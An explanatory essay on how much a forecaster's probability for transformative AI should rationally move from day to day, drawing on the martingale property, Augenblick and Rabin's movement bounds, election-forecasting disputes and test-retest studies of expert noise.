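# How Much Should One Person's Forecast of Transformative AI Change from Day to Day?

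## What is a forecast of transformative AI, and why does it change?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Nobody knows whether or when such AI will arrive, so people who study the question give probabilities. A timeline forecast is one person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. A credence is the probability a person gives to a single claim. An update is a change in a stated forecast, whatever its cause.

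Forecasters update often and disagree about whether they update too much. After a run of sharp revisions in November 2026, Tadepalli (2026) complained in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were updating too quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) worried in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that some were overreacting, but thought many of the same revisions were months overdue. Both criticisms assume some standard for how fast a forecast should change.

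### Two ways to state one belief

Take an imagined forecaster, Ines, who sits down on Monday 4 January 2027 and writes out her credence that transformative AI will have arrived by the end of each year:

| End of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% |

She can report this as the probability that the milestone will arrive by a fixed date, such as 40% by the end of 2030. She can also report her median date, the end of 2032, by which she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived.

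On Friday Ines says 47% by the end of 2030 and raises the later years by the same 7 points, which moves her median date to about August 2031. The shift in the median equals the change in probability divided by the steepness of the curve where it crosses 50%. Her curve climbs 5 points a year there, so 7 points move the median 1.4 years earlier. A modest change in probability can move the median much further when the curve is flatter. If hers climbed only 1 point a year, as it might for someone very unsure of the date, the same 7 points would move the median by seven years.

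Most published probability curves are lopsided, which makes it easy to confuse one summary statistic with another. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast from the research group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland put a 10% chance on full automation of coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. With a tail that long, the most likely year can fall well before the median. The group explained this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, after the Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared its old most likely year with the output of its new model. The group had moved its dates later, but part of the reported change came from comparing different statistics.

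A forecast also depends on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023 and split them at random. One half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that outdo human workers at every task, the first group's forecast reached 50% at 34 years and the second group's at 17. Random assignment makes the wording the likely cause, though the survey compared different people and so does not measure how much any one person would shift. Still, someone who thinks in probabilities one day and in dates another could well change their forecast without learning anything new.

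### Until what?

A date means little until the forecaster names the milestone. "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do almost everything, and the AI Futures Project has largely dropped the term from its own work because people define it so differently. Surveys and forecasting groups use narrower definitions, and these are the ones that matter most:

| Milestone | Condition |
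|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines working alone beat human workers on both quality and cost at every task |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could do the same for every occupation |
| AGI, as one expert panel defines it | A commercial system beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost |
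| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first row concerns effects in the world and the others concern abilities, so years could separate them even if progress went smoothly. Transformative AI is also the easiest term to misread. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* reported that most newcomers take it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" that business people talk about, which is a far smaller change. It added that the organisation's forecasts required only that AI had more or less locked in the transformation by the stated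 date, not that the transformation had already happened.

Small differences in how a question is worded can produce very large differences in the forecast date. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. The first question is about tasks and the second is about occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the researchers could not explain the gap of about 70 years.

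The date in a forecast may also depend on a condition. The panel definition of AGI in the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Someone who held both views would give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The panel's 75% date under the same condition was 2065, so a straight line between the two dates puts this person's unconditional median at around 2057, seven years later than a reader who overlooked the condition would think.

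Forecasts are hard to track over time because forecasters change their definitions. The AI Futures Project's headline milestone was first the Superhuman Coder, which had to match a company with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. It then became the less demanding Automated Coder and, in November 2026, the Superhuman AI Researcher. In its August 2026 update, the project also settled that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as technology allows, with no government slowing it down. Before that, some members had assumed something different from what the group's documents implied.

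A change like that could explain all of the movement in Ines's forecast over the week. Suppose she thinks transformative AI has a 47% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if nobody intervenes, and a 15% chance that a deliberate slowdown pushes it past that date. Her overall forecast is 0.85 × 47%, or about 40%. If she ignores the possibility of a slowdown when she answers on Friday, she will say 47% even though her beliefs haven't changed.

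### Four reasons for a different number on Friday

Now hold the milestone, the date and the conditions fixed. Four things can still turn 40% into some other number.

Forecasters usually give new evidence as the reason for changing a forecast. On Wednesday Ines reads a credible measurement showing that AI research has sped up more than she expected. To justify moving from 40% to 47%, the measurement must be about 1.3 times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030 as in one where it does not. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) named a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as the largest single influence on the November 2026 revisions. The report was about the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic, and they worked out that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even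 their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

Rethinking old evidence can change a forecast as much as new evidence can. Ines reads nothing new all week, but on Thursday she notices that she has counted the same obstacle twice, once as a shortage of chips and once as a shortage of money to buy them. She corrects the mistake, and her forecast becomes 47%. The AI Futures Project said in December 2025 that better modelling had changed its views more than new data had. In its earlier model, software research got no harder as the easy ideas ran out, and no one had noticed. Fixing this and other faults moved its median forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later.

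Rethinking, though, depends on judgment calls that might go differently next time. One parameter in the group's December 2025 model governs whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that this parameter alone could move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster posted a view of the dates, withdrew parts of it after "thinking more carefully", and conceded that these views "aren't that stable on reflection". Ines's double-counted obstacle is an error that she would find again on any careful rereading, but a change that the next rereading might reverse looks much more like noise.

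The probability of transformative AI by a fixed date should also fall predictably as time passes without it. Ines gave 10 points to each of the four years up to the end of 2030, so four uneventful days use up about a tenth of a point, and her 40% should fall to 39.9%. The effect is too small to notice over a week and cannot explain a rise to 47%, but it matters over a year. If 2027 goes by with no transformative AI and no other news, she should remove that year's 10 points and rescale the rest, which gives 30 out of the remaining 90, or 33%, by the end of 2030. Her median date moves from the end of 2032 to the end of 2033, so it is still six years away. A real year would also bring news. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said it expected another year of data to narrow its uncertainty on average, but that the uncertainty could also widen if the dates moved later, because the probability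 would then spread over more years of the long tail.

The last reason is noise. Nothing relevant happened between Monday and Friday, and Ines found no mistake. On Monday she was tired and had just watched a coding assistant fail at a simple task. On Friday she was cheerful, started from a different example, and did not look up what she had written before. If someone had asked her on Wednesday, she might have said 36%.

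In practice, a forecast can change for more than one reason at once. The late updates that Mowshowitz objected to were based on evidence that had been public for months before the forecaster considered it, so the changes were justified even though their timing was arbitrary.

### Noise, bias and the scoring of forecasts

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) uses "noise" to mean variation in judgments that should be identical, as when two doctors give identical patients different diagnoses. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case on different occasions with no new information, as when an official decides a case one way in the morning and another in the afternoon. In McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony insisted on including the word "unwanted" in the definition of noise. A forecast also varies when it moves because the world has changed, and nobody should want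 to remove that variation.

Bias is error that leans in one direction on average. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman and colleagues compare it to a team of shooters whose bullets land close together but away from the bull's-eye. Suppose the best reading of the evidence is 40%, and Ines, asked on five days, answers 33, 47, 38, 44 and 38. Her average is 40, so she has noise but no bias. A colleague who answers 50, 51, 49, 50 and 50 has a bias of 10 points and almost no noise. The colleague is steadier but has an average squared error of about 100, compared with about 24 for Ines. Steadiness alone doesn't show good judgment, since a forecaster who never looked at the news could also give the same answer every day.

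A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 40% of the things they call 40% likely come true. Checking this takes many settled questions. Calibration does not measure how much a person knows, because someone who gives every question the long-run average rate will be calibrated even though their forecasts are of little use.

The Brier score grades a single probability by its squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a permanent 50% earns 0.25. Here is how Ines's two numbers would do on her question about 2030:

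| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average, if the true chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| 47% | 0.281 | 0.221 | 0.245 |

Whichever way the question resolves, one forecast will score better than the other, possibly by luck. On average, the 7-point mistake worsens the score by 0.0049, the square of 0.07, which is tiny compared with how much a single outcome can change the score. Someone judging only by results would need nearly 800 resolved questions like this one before the average difference between the forecasts' scores was two standard errors from zero.

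### How much change is reasonable?

Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so Ines's 2030 question will yield one Brier score, and she can't tell from it whether her Monday or Friday forecast was better. We therefore have to study the changes in a forecast. We can ask one person for a credence about one milestone, then ask again a day, a week or a year later with the wording, date and conditions held fixed. How large a difference can new evidence, the correction of real errors and the passing of time explain, and how much is noise?

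The three intervals need separate answers. A year brings much more evidence about AI than an ordinary day, which brings hardly any, but noise such as the effect of a bad night's sleep can be as large in tomorrow's answer as in next year's. So noise should make up most of the movement from one day to the next and a much smaller share of the movement over a year. Researchers can check this without waiting for transformative AI. Probability theory limits rational belief change, since a rational person cannot expect their probability to be higher tomorrow than it is today. Experimenters can also ask the same person the same question twice and measure the difference between the answers, and forecasting tournaments provide thousands of questions whose outcomes are already known.

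## How much would a perfectly rational forecaster's number move?

Ines knows that tomorrow's AI news may well change her forecast, but if she is rational, she can't expect it to raise her forecast on average. Suppose she still gives a 40% chance to transformative AI by the end of 2030, and a research group is about to publish a measurement that will show either fast or slow AI progress. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 40 contain transformative AI by that date. The result is fast in 40 of the 100 futures, and 22 of those contain transformative AI. It is slow in the other 60, and 18 of those contain it. Ines should therefore say 55% after a fast result (22 out of 40) and 30% after a slow one (18 out of 60). Her average forecast tomorrow is 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 30% = 40%, the same as today. The average would still be 40% if the futures were divided differently between fast and slow results,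 because the total number containing transformative AI would still be 40.

A rational person's credences form a martingale, which means that the expected value of any later credence equals today's credence. This also applies to rethinking. If Ines expects that an afternoon of careful thought would raise her number on average, she should raise it now.

The evidence behind a forecast can move in a predictable direction. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the 1988 US presidential election. In July of that year, a well-informed political scientist could expect the polls to shift towards George H. W. Bush. The polls were not a martingale, but a good forecast in July would already have included the shift.

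### Movement and uncertainty

The martingale property limits the average direction of change. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) adds a limit on its size. The paper measures movement by squaring every change in a credence and adding up the squares. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so uncertainty is 0.25 at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational person, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

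A fast result on Ines's measurement moves her forecast 15 points, which is 0.0225 of movement, and a slow one moves it 10 points, which is 0.01. The average movement is 0.4 × 0.0225 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.015. Her uncertainty starts at 0.24 and ends at 0.2475 after a fast result or 0.21 after a slow one. The average of those is 0.225, so her uncertainty falls by 0.015 on average, the same amount as the average movement.

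In the proof, movement minus the fall in uncertainty for one step from p to q is (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)], which simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). Ines knows p today, and the martingale property makes the expected value of p − q zero, so the expression also has an expected value of zero. Adding up the steps extends the result to any length of time.

If the question eventually resolves, uncertainty ends at zero, so total expected movement equals the uncertainty at the start. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts whether both will land heads. Her credence starts at 25%, so her initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. Half the time the first toss is tails, and her credence drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average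 movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty. The average would be the same if she learned both results at once. Her credence would then jump to 100% a quarter of the time and drop to 0% otherwise, for an average movement of 1/4 × 9/16 + 3/4 × 1/16 = 3/16.

Squaring gives large changes more weight, so one 10-point change counts as much as a hundred 1-point changes. Without squaring, total movement would have no limit, because a rational credence can move back and forth in tiny steps and cover any total distance before it settles.

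### A daily yardstick

A 50% credence about a question that resolves in ten years has 0.25 of movement to spend, on average. If the evidence arrived evenly, each of the 3,652 days would get 0.25 ÷ 3,652 of it. The square root of that is 0.8 percentage points, the typical size of one day's change. Here is the same calculation for lower credences, and for a question about the end of 2030 as it stood on 5 December 2026:

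| Credence | Movement to spend | Ten years: per day | Ten years: per week | End of 2030: per day | End of 2030: per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8 points | 2.2 points | 1.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.7 points | 1.8 points | 1.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.5 points | 1.3 points | 0.8 points | 2.1 points |

Typical weekly changes are only about 2.6 times as large as daily ones, because some days' changes cancel others. Over a year, the ten-year forecast at 50% would typically move about 16 points.

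Ines's forecast was 40% on 4 January 2027, so if she is perfectly rational, the squares of her daily changes should add up to 0.24 on average by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that makes the typical change between Monday and Friday about 2.6 points, so her 7-point rise was nearly three times the typical change. One such week is easy to defend after a surprising report. But 49 moves of 7 points would account for the full 0.24, so someone who made one every month for four years would have almost no room to respond to other news.

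The total is an average, and it doesn't depend on when the movement happens. If Ines reads nothing until the answer arrives, her forecast jumps once, from 40% to 0% or 100%, and her expected movement is still 0.24. The daily figures therefore assume that evidence arrives evenly, and forecasters have argued about how realistic that is.

### How often should a credence move by one point?

In the online forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa considered forecasts of "AI doom", a catastrophe in which advanced AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. He modelled a credence as a random walk that starts at 50% and goes up or down one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. Each step is 0.01², or 0.0001, of movement, so the walk takes 0.25 ÷ 0.0001 = 2,500 steps on average, or four or five a week over ten years. Kwa expected fewer in practice,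 because big events would account for much of the movement, and guessed that an ideal market price would move by at least a point in about half of all weeks.

Lawrence Chan replied that the conclusion depends heavily on the model. Starting from 20%, the walk takes 1,600 steps on average. From 1% it averages 99 steps, but half the time it ends after one because the credence drops to zero. With 10-point steps, a walk from 50% averages only 25 steps.

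Chan also described a forecaster who has a 50% credence in catastrophe, thinks it equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, and expects no warning. After a fraction x of the ten years has passed without a catastrophe, the credence is (1 − x)/(2 − x). It falls by about 0.05 points in the first week, and the weekly fall grows to about 0.19 points by the last. (Chan's figure of 0.096 points is the weekly chance of the catastrophe, not the change in the credence.) The credence moves by more than a point in a week only if the catastrophe happens.

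Kwa's and Chan's forecasters both have an expected movement of exactly 0.25. For Chan's forecaster, all the quiet weeks together contribute less than 0.001 of that, and nearly all the rest comes from the jump to 100% in the futures where a catastrophe happens.

After talking it over, Kwa and Chan agreed in a joint statement that a random walk produces changes of a point or more in most weeks. So do versions with moderately heavy tails, and versions with occasional 10-point events, provided those events make up less than half of the variance. They also agreed that Chan's no-warning model almost never fits a sufficiently smart forecaster. Frequent 1-point updates can therefore be rational, though they advised against making them on purpose. Kwa thought AI was a subject where someone could reasonably make many small updates. Chan was unsure this was true of most people, but found it plausible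 for those who learn a lot about AI in an average week.

Whether Kwa or Chan is closer to the truth about transformative AI depends on how much warning there will be. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about how worry over AI should change with time, points out that a car accident gives almost no warning, so the driver's credence stays low and then shoots up within a second. Carlsmith expects more clues about AI, and evidence about timelines certainly arrives before the event, but it comes in lumps, as when the METR report prompted a wave of revisions in November 2026. If a few big events account for half of the movement, the typical daily change for a 50% credence about the end of 2030 falls from 1.3 points to 0.9.

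One commenter on Kwa's post noticed their probability of doom moving by 5 points every one to three weeks and attributed most of this to rethinking, not new evidence. A rational forecaster starting at 50% should make about 100 moves of that size over ten years, or somewhat less than one a month, so by that estimate the commenter was updating too much.

### Drift you can see coming

In Chan's model the credence falls almost every week, and the forecaster knows in advance that it will. This looks like a violation of the martingale property, and many people believe it is one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, mocked people who update slowly in predictable directions and praised "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". Research papers contain the same idea. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which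 tests the beliefs of AI agents, describes a rational agent as one that cannot predict the direction of its next update. (The tests themselves look at the average update, which is the right thing to check.)

Carlsmith gives a simple counterexample. You are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open a newspaper that will settle it. You can be 99% sure that your credence is about to rise, but only by one point. There is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

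Gregory Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, shows how common predictable updates are. The martingale property requires only that your future credence equal your current one on average, so most of the likely changes can be in one direction as long as a few large ones in the other direction balance them. Questions about whether something will happen by a date nearly always work like this, because each day without the event leaves less time for it to happen, as with Ines's credence about 2030.

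Lewis argues that drift is normal even without a deadline. Suppose that in January 2022 a forecaster gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. If Macron is the favourite, the next piece of news is more likely to help him than hurt him. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the expected forecast is still 60%, but the forecaster should expect the number to rise two times out of three.

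Predictable drift still has limits. Carlsmith says you should never give more than a 1 in x chance that your credence will one day be x times as high, so the chance that it ever doubles is at most 50%, and that it ever rises tenfold at most 10%. Suppose you freeze your credence at the moment it doubles. If that happened more than half the time, your average final credence would exceed your present one even if every other path ended at zero. So Ines, at 40%, should give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 80%, but she can give up to an 85% chance (40 ÷ 47) to reaching 47% at some point.

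Similarly, *Predictability of future credence changes* (Pruss, 2023) proves that someone who updates a finite number of times can't be sure that their credence will at some point be higher than it is now. The proof does not cover continuous updating, as the philosopher Alan Hájek's story about a cable repairman shows. The repairman will come after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m., with equal chances of morning and afternoon. However early he comes, there will be a moment after 8 when he has not yet come, and the afternoon will then be slightly more likely than it was at 8.

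Sometimes a forecaster's credence in an event should rise even though the event probably won't happen. In an example Carlsmith borrows from the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. In a mile you will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your credence will then rise to 10%. People who expect powerful AI but think it will probably turn out fine may be in a similar position, and should expect to become more worried before they become less so. But if the missing sign moved your credence from 8% to 50%, your earlier estimate was wrong.

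Carlsmith found this kind of mistake in one of his own estimates. He had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the relevant AI systems by then at 65%, which implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems arrived. He realised that he expected to be far more frightened when he faced such systems than an 8% chance would justify. Since he trusted that future reaction, his estimate was already too low.

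A steady trend can also come from counting the same evidence several times. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* defends slow drift with an example like Chan's, where each year without a solution to a problem makes disaster slightly more likely and a sudden solution would sharply lower the credence. A commenter added a different case, in which you hear one person after another announce the same belief and move a little each time, although they are all relying on the same evidence. You may well end up too confident. Jumping ahead to where your trend seems to be leading would then make things worse, and the right correction would be to undo some of the updates. AI forecasters who revise their dates after seeing colleagues revise theirs run the same risk.

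### Can an outsider tell?

The options trader and author Nassim Taleb began a years-long dispute among forecasters of American elections over whether a volatile forecast is proof of error. In *Election Predictions as Martingales*, Taleb (2017) treats a forecast as the price of a binary option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing otherwise. He argued that when the underlying quantity is very uncertain, the price should stay close to 50% and barely move. He criticized forecasters in 2016 whose numbers jumped from 48% to 15% even as they talked about how uncertain the race was. He wrote that anyone could profit from such a forecaster by buying when the forecast was low and selling when it was high.

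Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, answered that a forecaster who follows the rules of conditional probability always produces a martingale, so nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. Clayton also showed that more uncertainty need not make a forecast steadier. If a candidate's vote share follows a random walk and the candidate starts with an even chance of winning, then halfway to the election the forecast probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, however large or small the daily changes in vote share are. Larger changes pull the forecast for any given lead towards 50%, but they also tend to produce larger leads, and the two effects cancel. In 2016, FiveThirtyEight put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning between 55% and 85% over the last five months, and Clayton did not consider this proof of error.

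The daily yardstick assumes that movement is spread evenly over the period, and Clayton's example gives a rough check on that assumption. Halfway through the period in that example, the credence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Its average squared change from 50% is then 1/12, a third of the 0.25 expected over the whole period, so the other two thirds come in the second half. Over ten years, the typical daily change for a credence that starts at 50% would be about 0.7 percentage points in the first five years and 1.0 in the last five.

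Taleb and Madeka (2019) replied in *All roads lead to quantitative finance* that they did not object to a move from 55% to 85% over five months, but did object to abrupt changes over much shorter periods. They also gave a formula for the profit of a trader who always bets that a volatile forecast will return to its starting point, and who bets more the further it has strayed. This profit equals the total movement minus the squared distance between the first credence and the last. For a forecast that starts at 50% and ends at 0% or 100%, that squared distance is 0.25, so the profit equals the excess movement.

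This settles much of the dispute. The trader breaks even on average against a rational forecaster, as Clayton said, but a forecaster who habitually swings too much will lose money over many questions, as Taleb and Madeka said. Madeka made a similar point to the statistician Andrew Gelman about the Economist's election model. If the forecast for Donald Trump went from 20% to 40%, a trader who bought at the first price and sold at the second would profit whoever won. Gelman replied in *forecast betting odds* (2020) that his best guess of the probability in two months was the probability today. The trader profits only if the price rises, and one of Gelman's readers pointed out that it may never do so.

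Several commenters on *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues* (2020), a post on Gelman's blog, said that you can't tell from a single series of forecasts whether someone has moved too much. A series is a martingale relative to the forecaster's own information and model, and an outsider has neither. Others replied that a forecast that jumped between 1% and 99% every few days would obviously be wrong.

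Augenblick and Rabin show that when a rational person's credence starts at 50%, its total movement will exceed 5 less than 5% of the time, since otherwise the average would be above 0.25. With a more complicated argument they lowered this threshold to about 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true figure is near 1.31. Even 2.07 is a very loose limit. To reach it on a question about the end of 2030, a forecaster who started in December 2026 would have to change their number by 10 points about once a week for four years. One forecaster's record on one question will therefore almost never prove that they move too much. It can never prove that they move too little, because a rational forecaster can reach the right answer with almost no total movement. For example, if a politician will lose an election only by making a gaffe, an observer's credence in victory can rise from 50% to 100%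 in tiny steps.

Researchers need many questions for a useful test. Because excess movement averages zero for each rational forecaster on each question, researchers can pool thousands of forecasts without knowing what the right forecast was at any point. When Augenblick and Rabin did this with data from a forecasting tournament, they found about 20% too much movement.

The test assumes that the starting credence was sensible. Gelman raised this problem in *On the ethics of pollsters or journalists or political scientists betting* (2023), asking what happens if a forecaster keeps the probability stable but started with a forecast that was far off. Someone who realises that their old number was badly wrong should say "oops", as Carlsmith advises, and change it at once, however much movement that takes.

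### Why calibration misses the problem

A forecaster whose number swings too much can still be perfectly calibrated. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who forgets every signal except the latest. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at 50%, and each day brings a new signal that is right 75% of the time. This person says 75% whenever that day's signal points to yes and 25% whenever it points to no. When they say 75%, the answer turns out to be yes 75% of the time.

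Their forecasts, however, move far too much. On any day after the first, there is a 37.5% chance that the new signal disagrees with the last, and each disagreement moves them 50 points. That adds about 0.094 of movement a day on average, so in three days they reach the 0.25 that a rational forecaster would average over the whole question. After 20 days and a final jump to the truth, their average total is about 2.0, eight times the rational amount. By then, someone who combined all 20 signals would be almost certain of the answer.

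A calibration check compares each forecast with the outcome, not with the previous forecast. This person's wasted information would show up in their daily Brier score, which would stay at about 0.19 while the score of someone who remembered the signals fell towards zero.

### Forecasts that are dates

Many AI forecasters publish a date instead of a probability. The argument about the 100 futures also shows that a rational forecaster's mean date, the average of all possible arrival dates weighted by their probability, is a martingale. The median date is not, so the argument doesn't apply to forecasters who publish a median.

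Suppose you think transformative AI has about a 13% chance of arriving each year until it comes, which puts your median date five years away. If a year passes without it and you learn nothing else, the chance for each following year is still 13%, so your median is still five years away and has moved a year later. Arrival would move the median earlier, but not by enough to offset this, so you should expect the median to move about 0.3 years later over the coming year. Your mean date starts 7.2 years away and also moves a year later if nothing happens. Arrival within the year would move it 6.7 years earlier on average. Weighted by their probabilities, these two changes cancel, so you should expect no change in your mean.

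A forecaster who has said "five years away" for a decade may therefore have been consistent. On this view, there was a 25% chance that transformative AI would not arrive in those ten years, so its absence is only weak evidence that the forecaster's yearly probability was too high.

The size of the changes has a limit too. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for any quantity, the expected sum of squared changes in the mean equals the expected fall in variance. If your forecast has a standard deviation of 8 years, its variance is 64 squared years. If that variance falls evenly to zero over ten years, the typical change in the mean date is about 48 days per day, four months per week, or two and a half years per year. These changes are large because the forecast was so uncertain to begin with. With a standard deviation of 2 years, the typical daily change would be about 12 days.

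The mean is awkward for AI timelines because it depends on the far end of the distribution. Eli Lifland's forecast for the full automation of coding put 10% of its probability after 2085, and nobody can say much about how that 10% is spread over the following centuries. Anyone who thinks the milestone may never arrive has no mean date. That is a good reason to publish medians, as most people do, but the martingale property doesn't apply to medians.

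It is hard to tell whether a forecaster is rational from a series of mean dates without knowing the spread of each forecast. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of stated averages can be very likely for a rational person if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough in both directions. An arrival date can be centuries away but not in the past, so the proof applies more readily to large moves earlier than to large moves later. A rational forecaster could keep moving the mean date earlier, from 2060 to 2050 to 2040, provided that at each step there was a tiny chance of news that would move it centuries later. By the argument that limits doubling, however, a mean date five years away has at most a 38% chance (5 ÷ 13) of ever moving eight years later. If a forecaster with a mean date of 2040 also stated a standard deviation of 8 years, the squared moves should total 64 on average by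 the time the question is answered, and a single jump to 2032 would reach that total. A credence about a fixed date, such as Ines's 40% for the end of 2030, doesn't need a separately stated spread, because the uncertainty p(1 − p) follows from the credence.

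## How much does an expert's judgment vary when nothing has changed?

Ines is imaginary, but experimenters have measured how often real experts disagree with their own earlier answers. To do so, they have to separate this disagreement from other variation in judgment. Kahneman and colleagues sort the variation into three kinds. Level noise is a difference between people's averages, as when one judge gives longer sentences overall than another to the same ten defendants. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when an underwriter whose prices are usually low quotes a high one for a certain policy. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgment of the same case, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days, an example from strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*.

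Forecasters can show all three. Ines may give higher probabilities than a colleague on every AI question, be unusually doubtful about robots, and say 40% on Monday and 47% on Friday. Comparing her with the colleague on a single question mixes the three together, and their combined effect can be large. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating reflects actual performance and the rest is noise.

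A test–retest study isolates occasion noise by giving one person the same case twice. Her general leanings and her quirks about particular cases are the same both times, so any difference between her answers is occasion noise, provided she has learned nothing relevant in between and doesn't remember her first answer. If she remembers it, she will probably repeat it, and the study will understate the noise. The difference between the two answers varies more than either answer does, because both are noisy. If the differences have a standard deviation of 7 points, the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of about 5 (7 ÷ √2).

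### Experts who saw the same case twice

Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, gave seven experienced software consultants 60 written requests for small programming jobs and asked how many hours they would need for each. The consultants worked in three half-day sessions, about a month apart, and could not change earlier answers. Six of the requests appeared twice. On average, the higher of a consultant's two estimates was 71% above the lower one, and the median gap was 50%. One consultant estimated 16 hours for a job in one session and 40 hours for it a month later. Another estimated 80 hours and then 30. Every consultant had at least one pair of estimates in which the higher was at least double the lower.

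The first and second estimates had a correlation of 0.7, so the consultants could tell big jobs from small ones, but they were much less consistent about how many hours each would take. The average gap was 93% when both estimates were over eight hours and 68% for the rest, so small jobs, where an hour's difference looks large in percentage terms, don't explain the result.

Seven people are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely, and far too few to show whether steady estimators are also accurate. The researchers did compare steadiness with accuracy, using an earlier experiment from which they had chosen the seven consultants. In that experiment, the consultants estimated jobs and then carried them out. The steadiest consultant, with a median gap of 11%, had a median error of 81% there.

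Nobody has shown that forecasts of AI milestone dates vary as much as estimates of programming time. If they did, a forecaster who put a milestone six years away could easily put it nine years away a month later with no news in between.

In a larger test, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of fingerprints each, without telling them that they had judged the same pairs about seven months before. Each pair had one print like those found at crime scenes and one clean print from a known person. The examiners repeated about 90% each of their "same finger" and "different finger" decisions, and most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". They repeated only about 70% of their decisions on comparisons they had called difficult.

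Examiners usually did not repeat their errors when they saw the same pair again. The study retested 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly ruled out a true match, and the examiner repeated the error in 68 of them, or 30%. Four examiners were also retested on pairs they had wrongly declared matches, and none repeated the error.

The study also measured how often examiners repeated their decision about whether a print was clear enough to identify someone. They repeated it 92% of the time when they saw the print again within the first test, typically a week later, and 90% of the time after seven months. Nearly all the inconsistency appeared within days, as one would expect if noise affects an answer about as much after a week as after a year.

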